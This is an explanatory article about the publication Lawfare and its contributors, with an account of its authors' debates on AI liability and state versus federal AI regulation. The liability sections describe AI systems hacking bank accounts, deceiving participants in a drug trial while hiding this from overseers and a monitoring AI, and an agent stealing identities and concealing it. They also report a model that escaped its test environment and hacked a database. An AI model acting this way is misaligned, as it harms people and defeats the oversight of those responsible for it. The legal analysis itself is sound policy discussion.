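# Lawfare and its coverage of AI law, governance and security

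## What is Lawfare, and who produces its AI coverage?

Lawfare is an American online publication on national security law. The legal writer Benjamin Wittes and the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Robert Chesney started it as a blog in September 2010. The Lawfare Institute, a nonprofit in Washington, now publishes it in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Its free articles, research papers and podcasts cover armed conflict, intelligence, surveillance, the courts, cybersecurity and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Law professors employed elsewhere produce much of the AI material, and some of them also hold posts at organisations that take sides on AI policy.

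### From a blog to a staffed publication

The three founders wanted an outlet for short pieces that could keep up with events. Wittes (2010), in *Welcome to Lawfare*, defined its subject as the area where actions to protect the nation meet the nation's laws and legal institutions. His list of topics already included cybersecurity and biosecurity, along with court challenges by Guantánamo prisoners, targeted killing and the state secrets privilege. According to Harvard Law School's *All's Fair in Lawfare*, the founders launched the blog almost on a whim, and it almost immediately became popular with judges, journalists, and people on Capitol Hill and in the intelligence agencies. By July 2011, Lawfare had run 1,000 posts and was averaging more than 1,700 visits a day.

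In an explanation that The American Prospect (2010) reprinted, Goldsmith traced the blog's name to a 2001 paper by General Charles Dunlap, who defined lawfare as the use of law as a weapon of war. Dunlap had in mind weak adversaries who dishonestly invoked legal principles to constrain the United States. Wittes kept that meaning and added one he thought more important, the dispute among Americans over the law that governs their country's wars. An early Lawfare post reported the objection of a friend, who thought Dunlap's sense of the word disparaged the rule of law in warfare.

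Most of Lawfare's growth came from outside its original subject. Wittes (2020) reported in *Lawfare Turns Ten* that by its tenth birthday the site had drawn 6.2 million visits that year and its podcasts reached 1.4 million people a month. In June 2023 he dropped "blog" from the web address, partly because some databases refuse to carry blogs, according to an announcement reproduced in Akarinohon's *Lawfare Blog*. By the site's fifteenth birthday, more than 20 people were attending the Monday editorial meeting. In *The Situation*, Wittes (2025) listed things he had never foreseen, including technology policy, a court-reporting team, fellows from the FBI and the National Security Council, another fellow in Kyiv, a daily podcast and several academic paper series. He wrote that counterterrorism had receded and that disputes over the conduct of the executive branch had taken over much of the site.

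Brookings remains closely tied to Lawfare but is not its publisher. Wittes is a senior fellow there, and Scott Anderson, whom Lawfare lists as general counsel and senior editor, is a fellow. Some grant money for Lawfare's work has also gone to Brookings.

### How AI came into it

Lawfare came to AI through subjects it already covered. In 2018 Chesney and the law professor Danielle Citron wrote for the site about deepfakes, AI-made recordings that show people doing or saying things they never did. Longer work followed in the Digital Social Contract, one of the site's series of research papers, where Kevin Frazier, then an assistant professor at St. Thomas University, published *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulations*. According to Lawfare's summary of his position for a podcast episode, AI regulation was still young, had little theory behind it and was poorly enforced, and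 governments needed targeted research into the risks of particular models.

Lawfare covers AI regularly on the podcast Scaling Laws. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025), in *Lawfare Presents*, announced it on 2 July 2025 as a joint venture of Lawfare and the University of Texas School of Law, with themselves as hosts. Alan Rozenshtein is Lawfare's research director. The first episode covered the collapse of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Most episodes since have been interviews of 40 minutes to an hour, with quick discussions of breaking news in between. When Anthropic released a new AI constitution for its model Claude (a document setting out the values and conduct a developer wants its model to have), Frazier and Rozenshtein each wrote an article about it for Lawfare. Jakub Kraus, the site's reporting fellow, then questioned both of them on the podcast. Guests in the episodes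 around Scaling Laws' *TRAILER* include a member of OpenAI's product policy staff, a Connecticut state senator, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the founder of a company that builds AI for judges.

In autumn 2026 Frazier recorded episodes of Scaling Laws in front of audiences at universities. Blosser (2026) joined one of these in Eugene, *Scaling Laws Roadshow at Univ. of Oregon*, a conversation with Oregon's chief AI officer about the state's Medicaid chatbot. Rozenshtein appeared less often. Frazier hosted all five of the weekly episodes released from 15 September to 13 October, one of them with Kate Klonick as guest co-host. The episode totals on podcast directories are unreliable because they appear to include episodes of an earlier Lawfare show, Arbiters of Truth. They go back to 2022, three years before Scaling Laws launched, and the feed's address still contains the earlier show's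 name.

Four terms come up constantly in this work:

- A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.
- Tort liability is the duty to pay people one has wrongfully harmed, which the injured enforce through private lawsuits; Lawfare has run a series of essays with Georgetown on how it should apply to AI.
- Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and Frazier's views on state AI laws turn largely on it.
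- Export controls are government limits on selling or sending goods and technology abroad, which in AI mainly means advanced chips.

### The main contributors

Rozenshtein is an associate professor of law at the University of Minnesota and a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division. According to a February 2026 biography attached to Frazier, Rozenshtein and Labenz (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, he is also a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings and a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations, and he consults on technology policy. The biography does not name any clients.

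Frazier's affiliations have changed, and Lawfare has not always listed them in the same way. When he published his paper on research and regulation, he helped run the Center for Law and AI Risk. He was also at Lawfare on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports reporting on AI. By February 2026 he was directing the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas and was a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technologies. In a press release on 6 February, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, announced that he had joined it as an adjunct research fellow and warned against "reactionary, heavy-handed regulations". The Civitas Institute's undated biography, *Kevin Frazier*, lists him as a senior fellow there too.

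He was a senior fellow at Abundance in late September 2026, according to the description of the *Scaling Laws* episode of 29 September. His biography for the 1 December episode, in which Drew discussed reporting on frontier AI (Drew 2026, in *Scaling Laws*), lists only his posts at Lawfare and Texas. He may have left Abundance, or someone may have shortened the biography.

The other regular AI contributors had these positions on Lawfare's *Masthead* as it stood in July 2026:

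| Contributor | Role at Lawfare | Outside post |
|---|---|---|
| Kate Klonick | Senior editor | Associate professor of law, St. John's University |
| Renée DiResta | Contributing editor | Associate research professor, McCourt School of Public Policy, Georgetown University |
| Chinmayi Sharma | Contributing editor | Associate professor, Fordham Law School |
| Peter Salib | Contributing editor | Assistant professor of law, University of Houston; also co-directs the Center for Law and AI Risk |
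| Ashley Deeks | Contributing editor | Professor of law, University of Virginia |
| Peter Harrell | Contributing editor | Visiting scholar, Institute of International Economic Law, Georgetown University |
| Jakub Kraus | Tarbell Fellow | None listed |

In July, Lawfare's masthead still listed Frazier as a fellow of the Texas programme, months after Lawfare had begun calling him the programme's director. It also had no entry for Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. Lawfare introduced him as a Scaling Laws co-host on 29 September, in the episode with Purser (2026, *Lawfare Daily*). Bores votes on state legislation, one of Scaling Laws' main subjects, so listeners ought to know about his office when he hosts. Lawfare did mention it in that episode.

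### Rules for authors

Under Lawfare's *Editorial Guidelines*, a typical article is 1,500 to 3,000 words long and centres on legal or policy analysis. The editors almost never accept op-eds or pieces that sound like them. They ask authors to treat opposing views fairly and to use links instead of footnotes, and they discourage articles that end by demanding that Congress act on an issue the author cares about. Authors keep their copyright but give Lawfare exclusivity for the first 90 days.

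The editors refuse articles that generative AI has "primarily authored". Authors may use AI for research and for help with drafting, and disclosing this is optional. But an author who cites AI output as a source, such as an analysis of a very large set of documents, must disclose the use of AI, describe the method and explain why it was appropriate.

Just Security, a comparable online publication on law and security, has different rules. Its September 2026 version requires authors to write the text themselves, and disclosing AI use does not excuse a breach. Authors may use AI for research or data work, but they must tell the editors about any substantive use and, where it matters, tell readers too. If authors keep to these rules, readers of Just Security can be somewhat more confident than readers of Lawfare that a person wrote the sentences.

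The two also differ on authors' conflicts of interest. Just Security requires authors to disclose, in the article or in an editor's note, when they have had a part in a legal matter they write about or when they discuss a report or project of their own organisation. Authors report other possible conflicts to the editors. Just Security wants these disclosures with the article because an author's short biography is the same under every piece they have published there.

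Lawfare's guidelines contain no rule of this kind. Readers have to rely on authors' biographies, which Lawfare updates after publication. For example, Lawfare now states beneath *Lawfare Profile in the New York Times Magazine* (Hennessey and Wittes, 2017) that Susan Hennessey "was" executive editor, although she held the job when she wrote the piece. If Lawfare did the same with an AI article, later readers would see the author's current affiliations but not the ones that were relevant when it was written. This is a real gap for someone like Frazier, who has held several think-tank posts in quick succession. The editors could close it by adding one line to each article.

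### Money

The Lawfare Institute has been tax-exempt since 2014, according to Granted AI's *Lawfare Institute*. It is small, taking in about $1.85 million in 2024 and spending about $2.08 million, according to Siviq's compilation of tax filings. Revenue fell 2.4% from the year before, while spending rose 24%. The institute ran a deficit of $223,000 and was left with net assets of $833,000, roughly five months of spending at the 2024 rate. Wittes was right about the staff when he said in 2025 that Lawfare was growing while other media shrank, but the institute drew on reserves in 2024 to pay for that growth.

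Foundations supply a large share of Lawfare's funding. Grantable's *Lawfare Institute*, which is also based on tax filings, counts $4.6 million in grants from 18 funders between 2018 and 2024. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $2.12 million of that, the Knight Foundation $745,000, the Pritzker Military Foundation $505,000 and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $400,000. The last of these mostly passes on money from individual donors' accounts, so the original giver is hard to trace. Hewlett's largest known grant, $1.05 million over three years from July 2021, came from its cybersecurity programme and was not tied to a project, according to Hewlett Foundation's *For General Operating Support*. Two years later, Hewlett made a grant to Brookings for Lawfare's reporting on Congress. Under the terms in Hewlett Foundation's *For Support Of Lawfare's Congressional Coverage*, the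 newsroom keeps its editorial independence.

The Lawfare Institute has also raised $777,000 from about 5,000 supporters on one donation site, and Wittes wrote in 2025 that reader support was a growing part of the budget. He also wrote that Lawfare does not rely on website advertising. That statement covers only the website, and Lawfare offers paying supporters an ad-free version of its podcasts and invites companies to become sponsors.

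### Two criticisms

Glenn Greenwald, the journalist best known for reporting Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, has accused Lawfare of deference to people in power. Emily Bazelon quoted him in a profile of the site for the *New York Times Magazine* in March 2017. Hennessey and Wittes responded to the profile the same day but did not address Greenwald's point by name. They wrote that Lawfare has no institutional positions and that its contributors hold diverse views but share an interest in disciplined discussion and a belief that people on the other side are "interlocutors, not enemies". In an earlier example of this approach, Wittes (2014) agreed with Greenwald in *A Very Brief Reply to Glenn Greenwald* that newspapers, not Snowden, were responsible for the stories they chose to print.

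The reply answers only part of the charge. Writers can disagree with one another and still come from the same small professional circle, and Lawfare's masthead includes many former Justice Department and FBI officials. Wittes counts government experience among the sources of the site's authority. But the site's record does not fit the picture of deference to whoever holds office very well. According to a line from Bazelon's profile that the Stimson Center reproduces, Lawfare's writers criticised parts of President Obama's policy on drone killings while explaining and defending the legal arguments around it. Wittes called Donald Trump a threat to national security when Trump was a candidate. A year or so later, President Trump quoted Lawfare with approval because one of its writers had found fault with a court ruling against his travel ban. Lawfare does seem to take the arguments of government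 lawyers seriously and usually to start from them.

The other criticism concerns AI directly. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accused donors worried about AI risk of shaping the news through the Tarbell Center, which places reporters in newsrooms and pays their salaries. The center's funders include Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The newspaper reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found AI safety and regulation among their most frequent topics. It did not name Lawfare, but the accusation also applies to Lawfare, which has had at least two Tarbell Fellows, Frazier and Kraus.

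Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that fellows and their host newsrooms have complete autonomy and that the centre never directs coverage. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Semafor's media editor Tani (2025) reports that people at several of the newsrooms said the same, and that Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions. Tani thought the fellows had produced legitimate scoops, some of them favourable to AI, but still advised editors to think twice before hosting journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view.

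The *Examiner*'s count of topics is weak evidence because reporters assigned to AI will write about safety and regulation whoever pays them, and the newspaper did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters. Tarbell's own fundraising appeal is better evidence for the critics. In Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, the centre says it hopes newsrooms will treat AI at least as urgently as climate change and employ teams who understand its "societal-scale risks". A funder with that aim can influence which subjects get a reporter without editing any drafts.

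However, Frazier, Lawfare's best-known former fellow, published a paper during his fellowship arguing for putting research ahead of regulation. He later took posts at Abundance and Cato, where suspicion of AI regulation is the usual view. One career can't show how the programme works in general, but it suggests that readers who check Lawfare's AI authors for outside ties should look for them on both sides of the regulation debate.

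## What have Lawfare's authors argued about who should pay for AI harms?

Lawfare's writers on AI liability mostly agree that developers should pay for at least some of the harm their models cause. They disagree about whether a victim should have to show that the developer was careless, and about how far lawsuits can replace regulation. They took most of these positions in 2024, when there were few real cases. Families have since sued chatbot companies over suicides, and a German court has ordered Google to stop showing a false AI summary.

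Four ideas from tort law run through the debate:

- Negligence makes a defendant pay only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the injury.
- Strict liability makes a defendant pay even if it took all due care. American courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas.
- Products liability makes sellers answer for defective products. It has a reputation for strictness, but many of its rules now resemble negligence.
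- Punitive damages come on top of compensation, to punish the defendant and deter others.

### Lawsuits as a stopgap

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argued that tort law should fill the gap until the United States regulates frontier AI, and should supplement regulation after that. Developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone they foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage, so victims can sue without a new statute.

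In the first scenario, careless development, researchers testing a new model ask it to write a sophisticated computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages property around the world. In the second, autonomous misbehavior, a user gives a released model a harmless goal such as making money, and the model pursues it by hacking into bank accounts. In the third, intentional misuse, a company releases a system without checking how people might abuse it or adding reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm that he could not have built otherwise.

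The first scenario has since come close to happening. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked another company's database, as Ramakrishnan recounts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Van der Merwe and colleagues thought a developer could plausibly be held liable in all three situations. They were least sure about misuse, because courts often excuse a defendant when a third party does something the defendant could not foresee. AI companies warn about misuse themselves, which makes it hard for them to call it unforeseeable. But judges can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly, and some have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings.

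The article defends lawsuits partly for their flexibility. A court can judge each accident after the fact, while a regulator has to write rules for a technology that keeps changing. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But the authors saw serious limits. If a thief uses AI to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages stops growing once an accident is large enough to bankrupt it. Cases can take years or decades, and most viable claims settle, which gives judges few chances to develop the law. The authors also feared that the boldest developers would be the ones that most underestimate their own risks. If they had to choose between regulation and tort law, they would probably choose regulation.

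### Weil's proposal

The law professor Gabriel Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024). He argued that developers gain from risky models while other people bear much of the risk, and that the standard economic remedy is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. A tax works well for carbon emissions because economists can estimate the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, while nobody can trace a particular disaster to a particular source. Weil expects the harm from AI to be harder to estimate in advance and easier to trace afterwards, so he favors liability.

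He accepts that ordinary compensation cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. He proposes charging the developer for that risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and it hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue. The system was plainly willing to deceive the people in charge of it, and they were lucky to find out from a drug trial. Weil's damages work like this:

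1. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million.
2. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
3. Dividing that among the hundred participants gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages.

Each participant would therefore receive 200 times as much in punitive damages as in compensation. That ratio is a serious legal problem because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. Weil acknowledges that courts dislike high multiples, though he says some precedents support them. He also acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which most victims of AI could not prove. He answers that state courts or legislatures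 can change the doctrine. This works for the recklessness requirement but less well for the ratio, because states cannot override a constitutional limit.

The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. If its estimate were ten times too high or too low, each participant's award would be $200 million or $2 million. Weil calls this a formidable challenge but points out that regulators must make similar estimates, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be. A jury would at least know how one system had failed. That is a fair reply, although a regulator can revise a bad estimate more easily than a court can reopen a judgment.

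A deeper difficulty is that the developer pays the $2 billion only if something goes wrong on a small scale first and the victims win. Suppose this happens in one of every ten deployments as risky as the clinical trial. The developer would then pay, on average, only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Awards would have to be ten times as large, or 2,000 times compensation, to make up the difference.

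Weil admits that his scheme works poorly if near misses are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either. The OpenAI model's escape is evidence for his view on hacking, since it was a warning well short of catastrophe. It is harder to be confident that a similar warning would precede an AI-assisted bioweapon.

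His other remedy avoids the wait by having legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance that rises with their models' dangerous capabilities. A company would then face the cost as soon as it deployed a model. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy its model. This looks like the more practical half of the proposal, but it needs insurers willing to sell the policies. Van der Merwe and colleagues had already warned that insurers usually cap what they will pay and might find catastrophic AI risk impossible to cover.

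Compulsory insurance brings the two sides closer than Weil's title suggests. He calls the requirement a hybrid of liability and regulation, and wants legislation because courts may move too slowly. He also accepts that tort law cannot handle election interference, may need help from regulation against hacking by foreign states, and cannot address some effects of releasing models openly. For example, if Meta's open model helps a Chinese laboratory catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out something dangerous, the victims cannot plausibly sue Meta.

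The earlier article mentions the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the liability of nuclear power companies, only as an example of a legislature changing tort law. One of his criticisms is that the act would not be a good model for AI, but the article doesn't suggest it as one.

### The builders or the product

Weil favored strict liability partly because it doesn't require courts to decide how careful a developer should have been. Two September 2024 essays in Lawfare's series with Georgetown dealt with fault quite differently.

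In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) wanted courts to look at the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. He thought too much talk about AI technology lets those people distance themselves from the harm they cause. The usual standard would be reasonable care, meaning what a reasonably prudent AI modeler would have done. An amateur could not plead ignorance of common techniques, though nobody would have to apply cutting-edge research. Following industry practice would not be enough if the whole industry was too careless.

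Software engineers have never agreed on what reasonable practice is, so Choi suggested that customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, might suit AI better. Under that standard, courts consider whether the defendant departed from an established practice in the field, and they accept a minority school of thought even if most practitioners reject it. Courts could still punish obviously unacceptable conduct, and experts would have to explain in public what the custom was.

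Judging AI developers by customary care would leave room for experiment in a young field, but it would also let the industry set much of its own standard. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If they all skipped the same precaution, a customary care standard might shield them from liability when a reasonable care standard would not.

Choi thought the law could treat the workers themselves as either ordinary employees or professionals. If they were ordinary employees, their employer would also be liable for their negligence, which would give the company a strong reason to buy insurance. It might also give the company a reason to hand risky work to contractors. If they were professionals, they would probably need malpractice insurance, which did not yet exist for AI, and perhaps licenses. Choi did not think professional status required licensing, though he recognized that licensing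 would keep some unqualified people out.

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, preferred to examine the finished system. She placed AI in a history that began with cars, when courts started letting injured people sue manufacturers they had never dealt with. Mass production later led to strict liability for defective goods. Courts then softened the rules for design claims, and most now weigh a design's risks against its benefits.

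The first question is whether AI is a product. Courts have traditionally asked whether a thing is tangible, with odd results. They have treated aeronautical charts as products, but not a mushroom guide whose readers became severely ill. Sharkey would instead ask whether a system is mass-produced and exposes many people to the same danger. The general version of ChatGPT would then look like a product, while an agent trained on one law firm's files might look more like a service. Alternatively, courts could place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

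In many cases Choi and Sharkey would both ask whether someone behaved reasonably, since both recognize that products liability has moved toward negligence. They differ over what the victim has to show. Under Sharkey's approach, the victim can point to a dangerous design without proving which engineer or manager made a mistake. Choi worried that this encourages companies to release a model and disclaim responsibility for what happens next. Sharkey has a good answer, which is that sellers can have duties to test and warn after a sale. She argued that even the maker of an image generator might have to act if it learned that other people were adapting the generator to produce sexual images of children.

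### Ramakrishnan returns to the argument

Two years after the Lawfare exchange, Ramakrishnan published a long defense of negligence in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, much of it a reply to Weil. He mainly objects that strict liability doesn't account for the good a model does. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, a general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, and developers might respond by making their models worse teachers.

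Weil had proposed government subsidies to reward the public benefits of AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles a particular request. If a piece of code is usually harmless but occasionally useful to criminals, even a heavily subsidized company saves money by refusing to write it. A subsidy that rewarded each useful answer could solve this, but it would be very hard to run. The objection is convincing for everyday uses of AI but weaker for rare and extremely dangerous capabilities, where more refusals might be welcome. Ramakrishnan doubts, however, that courts could identify those capabilities.

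He also argues that strict liability gives poor incentives when a company faces ruin. In one of his examples, a developer might cause a $200 billion catastrophe but can lose no more than its $5 billion in assets. It can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns below add each program's cost to the expected loss.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total | Society's expected total |
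|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer does best with the basic program, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone else. Negligence gives the developer another reason to pay for the comprehensive program, because a jury might find that a company that did so took reasonable care and owes nothing. This incentive depends on juries being able to recognize good safety work.

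The example shows that strict liability fails with ordinary compensation, which Weil had already said was inadequate for catastrophes, but it leaves out the punitive damages he proposed. If a developer had to pay the expected loss after a near miss, moving from the basic program to the comprehensive one would cut that payment from $2 billion to $200 million. Whether the reduction would justify the comprehensive program's extra $190 million cost would again depend on how often near misses happen.

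Weil later argued that a developer cannot be held liable for negligence when its model fails in a way that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. He found no AI developer that had argued as a defense in court that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

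He would still make negligence easier to prove. Under his "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, a victim could get to a jury by showing that the model had done something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, without further evidence of carelessness. He is also open to products liability but thinks it may not cover a model that is stolen or that a company uses only internally.

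Ramakrishnan's views on regulation have shifted. The 2024 Lawfare article favored regulation over tort law if a choice was necessary. That September, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he considered regulation urgent, because "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging".

Another of Ramakrishnan's reasons is that he fears lawsuits will discourage companies from looking for risks, because a record of known dangers helps the next plaintiff. Sharkey instead expects lawsuits to bring out information about risks, as they have with prescription drugs. Both effects are real, but the comparison with drugs supports Ramakrishnan. Drug manufacturers must submit trial results to a regulator before they sell anything and must update their warnings afterwards. Without similar duties, an AI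 company has more freedom to avoid investigating risks.

### The chatbot lawsuits

The first major American cases concern conversations with chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her teenage son killed himself. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss the case and accepted that the chatbot could count as a product. The ruling supported Sharkey's position, but it came before trial and does not bind other courts. Ramakrishnan cites a January 2026 Bloomberg Law report that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases. The settlement ended the best-known test of whether a chatbot can count as a product before an appeals court could rule, much as the 2024 article had warned.

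*Raine v. OpenAI* has more to do with carelessness. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager, filed the suit in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. They also allege that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on mental health, and had built in safeguards. It also alleged that Raine had a mental illness before he used the chatbot.

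OpenAI's argument about testing is a defense to negligence, so it would not matter under true strict liability. The argument about mental illness concerns causation and would matter under either rule. Ramakrishnan expects judges to accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, which may be why the allegations about a rushed release are so important to the family's case.

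Many more families have sued. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents some of them, announced another three suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. By 1 December, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the families were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

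A Florida case comes closer to the misuse scenario of 2024. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Van der Merwe and colleagues had identified foreseeability as the weak point in such suits.

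### Whose words are they?

AI companies might also try to avoid paying by invoking Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from many lawsuits over content that other people provide. Choi reported substantial doubts that the law covers AI output, because the AI system generates the text itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues opposed giving frontier developers new protection as broad as Section 230's. They were cautious even about protecting companies that meet safety standards, since those companies would have less reason to exceed them.

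A Munich court has faced a similar question under German law. In early 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, described a publishing house and its subsidiary as running scams and linked them to fraudulent firms. The sources Google cited contained no such connection. In May the court ordered Google to stop because it considered the summary Google's own statement, as Cofone explained for Lawfare in *AI Overviews and the Limits of the Search Safe Harbor* (2026).

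Search engines have had legal protection for more than two decades on the condition that they pass on what others have written. Cofone argues that if the German court's reasoning holds and spreads, generative features built on top of search will lose that protection. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, also thought the decision could affect every AI answer engine. The ruling is provisional, and Google has said it will appeal.

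The order Cofone describes stops a false statement but does not compensate the publishers for it. If an American court adopted the same reasoning, Google would lose its Section 230 defense, but the publishers would still have to prove defamation or some other wrong to win damages.

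## What have Lawfare's authors argued about who should set the rules for AI companies?

Most of Lawfare's writers think Congress should eventually set the main rules for frontier developers. They disagree about whether it should stop the states from acting in the meantime, and about what it should enact in exchange. So far the states have moved faster than Congress. California's law on frontier AI is in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Other Lawfare articles deal with rules that apply more directly to the models, including the constitutions that developers write for them.

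### The case for Congress

In June 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their models could not cause $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure or lead to mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

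Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, gave three reasons for leaving AI safety rules to Congress. They doubted that California, with a $60 billion budget deficit, could hire the experts it would need, and they feared a patchwork of state rules. Their main objection was that, because most of the leading developers are in California, its legislature would be choosing an acceptable level of risk for Americans who have no vote there.

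Some Lawfare authors wanted Congress to override only some state laws, mainly those on how companies build models. States could still set their own rules for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024.

Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, proposed either a national standard that overrode state rules or a temporary moratorium on new ones, during which existing consumer protection law would still apply. They counted a thousand AI bills in just over four months, nearly all in state legislatures, and warned that small companies could not afford to comply with dozens of different laws. The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden, since most bills never pass. Their stronger evidence was a warning from Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado, who signed his state's law on AI discrimination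 but said that a patchwork of such laws would deter competition.

### The moratorium and its defeat

That month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who writes about AI, objected in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (2025) that the ban would remove state protections without replacing them. They pointed to 20 states' laws on election deepfakes, all of which the ban would have blocked.

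They also thought the ban probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. That argument is weaker, because Congress has often displaced state laws under its power over interstate commerce. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* reproduces an earlier open letter that answered Frazier and Thierer by name and called their article a good statement of the "Big Tech position". Lawfare's version leaves out that reply.

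The Senate shortened the ban to five years, exempted laws that do not single out AI, and tied it to federal broadband money. It then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The first episode of Scaling Laws covered the defeat the next day, with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as guests. They discussed the ban's confusing wording, the split among Republicans over technology, and whether Congress had failed to act or chosen not to. Thierer and both hosts had already argued in Lawfare for some form of preemption.

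Frazier also defended the moratorium in another publication, AI Frontiers, where Gabriel Weil replied to him. According to Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, Frazier argued that norms around AI were too new for courts to rely on existing tort law, that states lacked the expertise to apply liability consistently, and that differing rules would hurt small developers most.

Weil, whose case for strict liability also appeared in Lawfare, answered that liability creates much less of a patchwork than regulation does. With fifty sets of safety rules, a company would have to follow each one, while strict liability would only require it to pay for the harm it causes.

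He gave the example of a Rhode Island bill he helped design. It could apply if, for example, a user told an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent stole people's identities and hid this from the user. Under current law, the victims might have to prove that the developer skipped a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

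This is a good answer on compliance costs, but it only partly answers Ball and Rozenshtein, because a developer can't easily build a separate model for Rhode Island and would have to consider that state's law when designing one for everybody. Still, making developers pay for injuries after they happen is less intrusive than SB 1047's rules on building models. Weil went too far in saying that the moratorium would leave "no accountability at all". The Senate's exemption would probably have preserved ordinary negligence suits, though not an AI-specific law like Rhode Island's. Weil was open to federal liability rules but did not trust Congress to pass any.

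### Step by step

Republicans tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) used the occasion to ask how Congress had divided power over earlier technologies. Charlie Bullock works at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank that Weil is also affiliated with.

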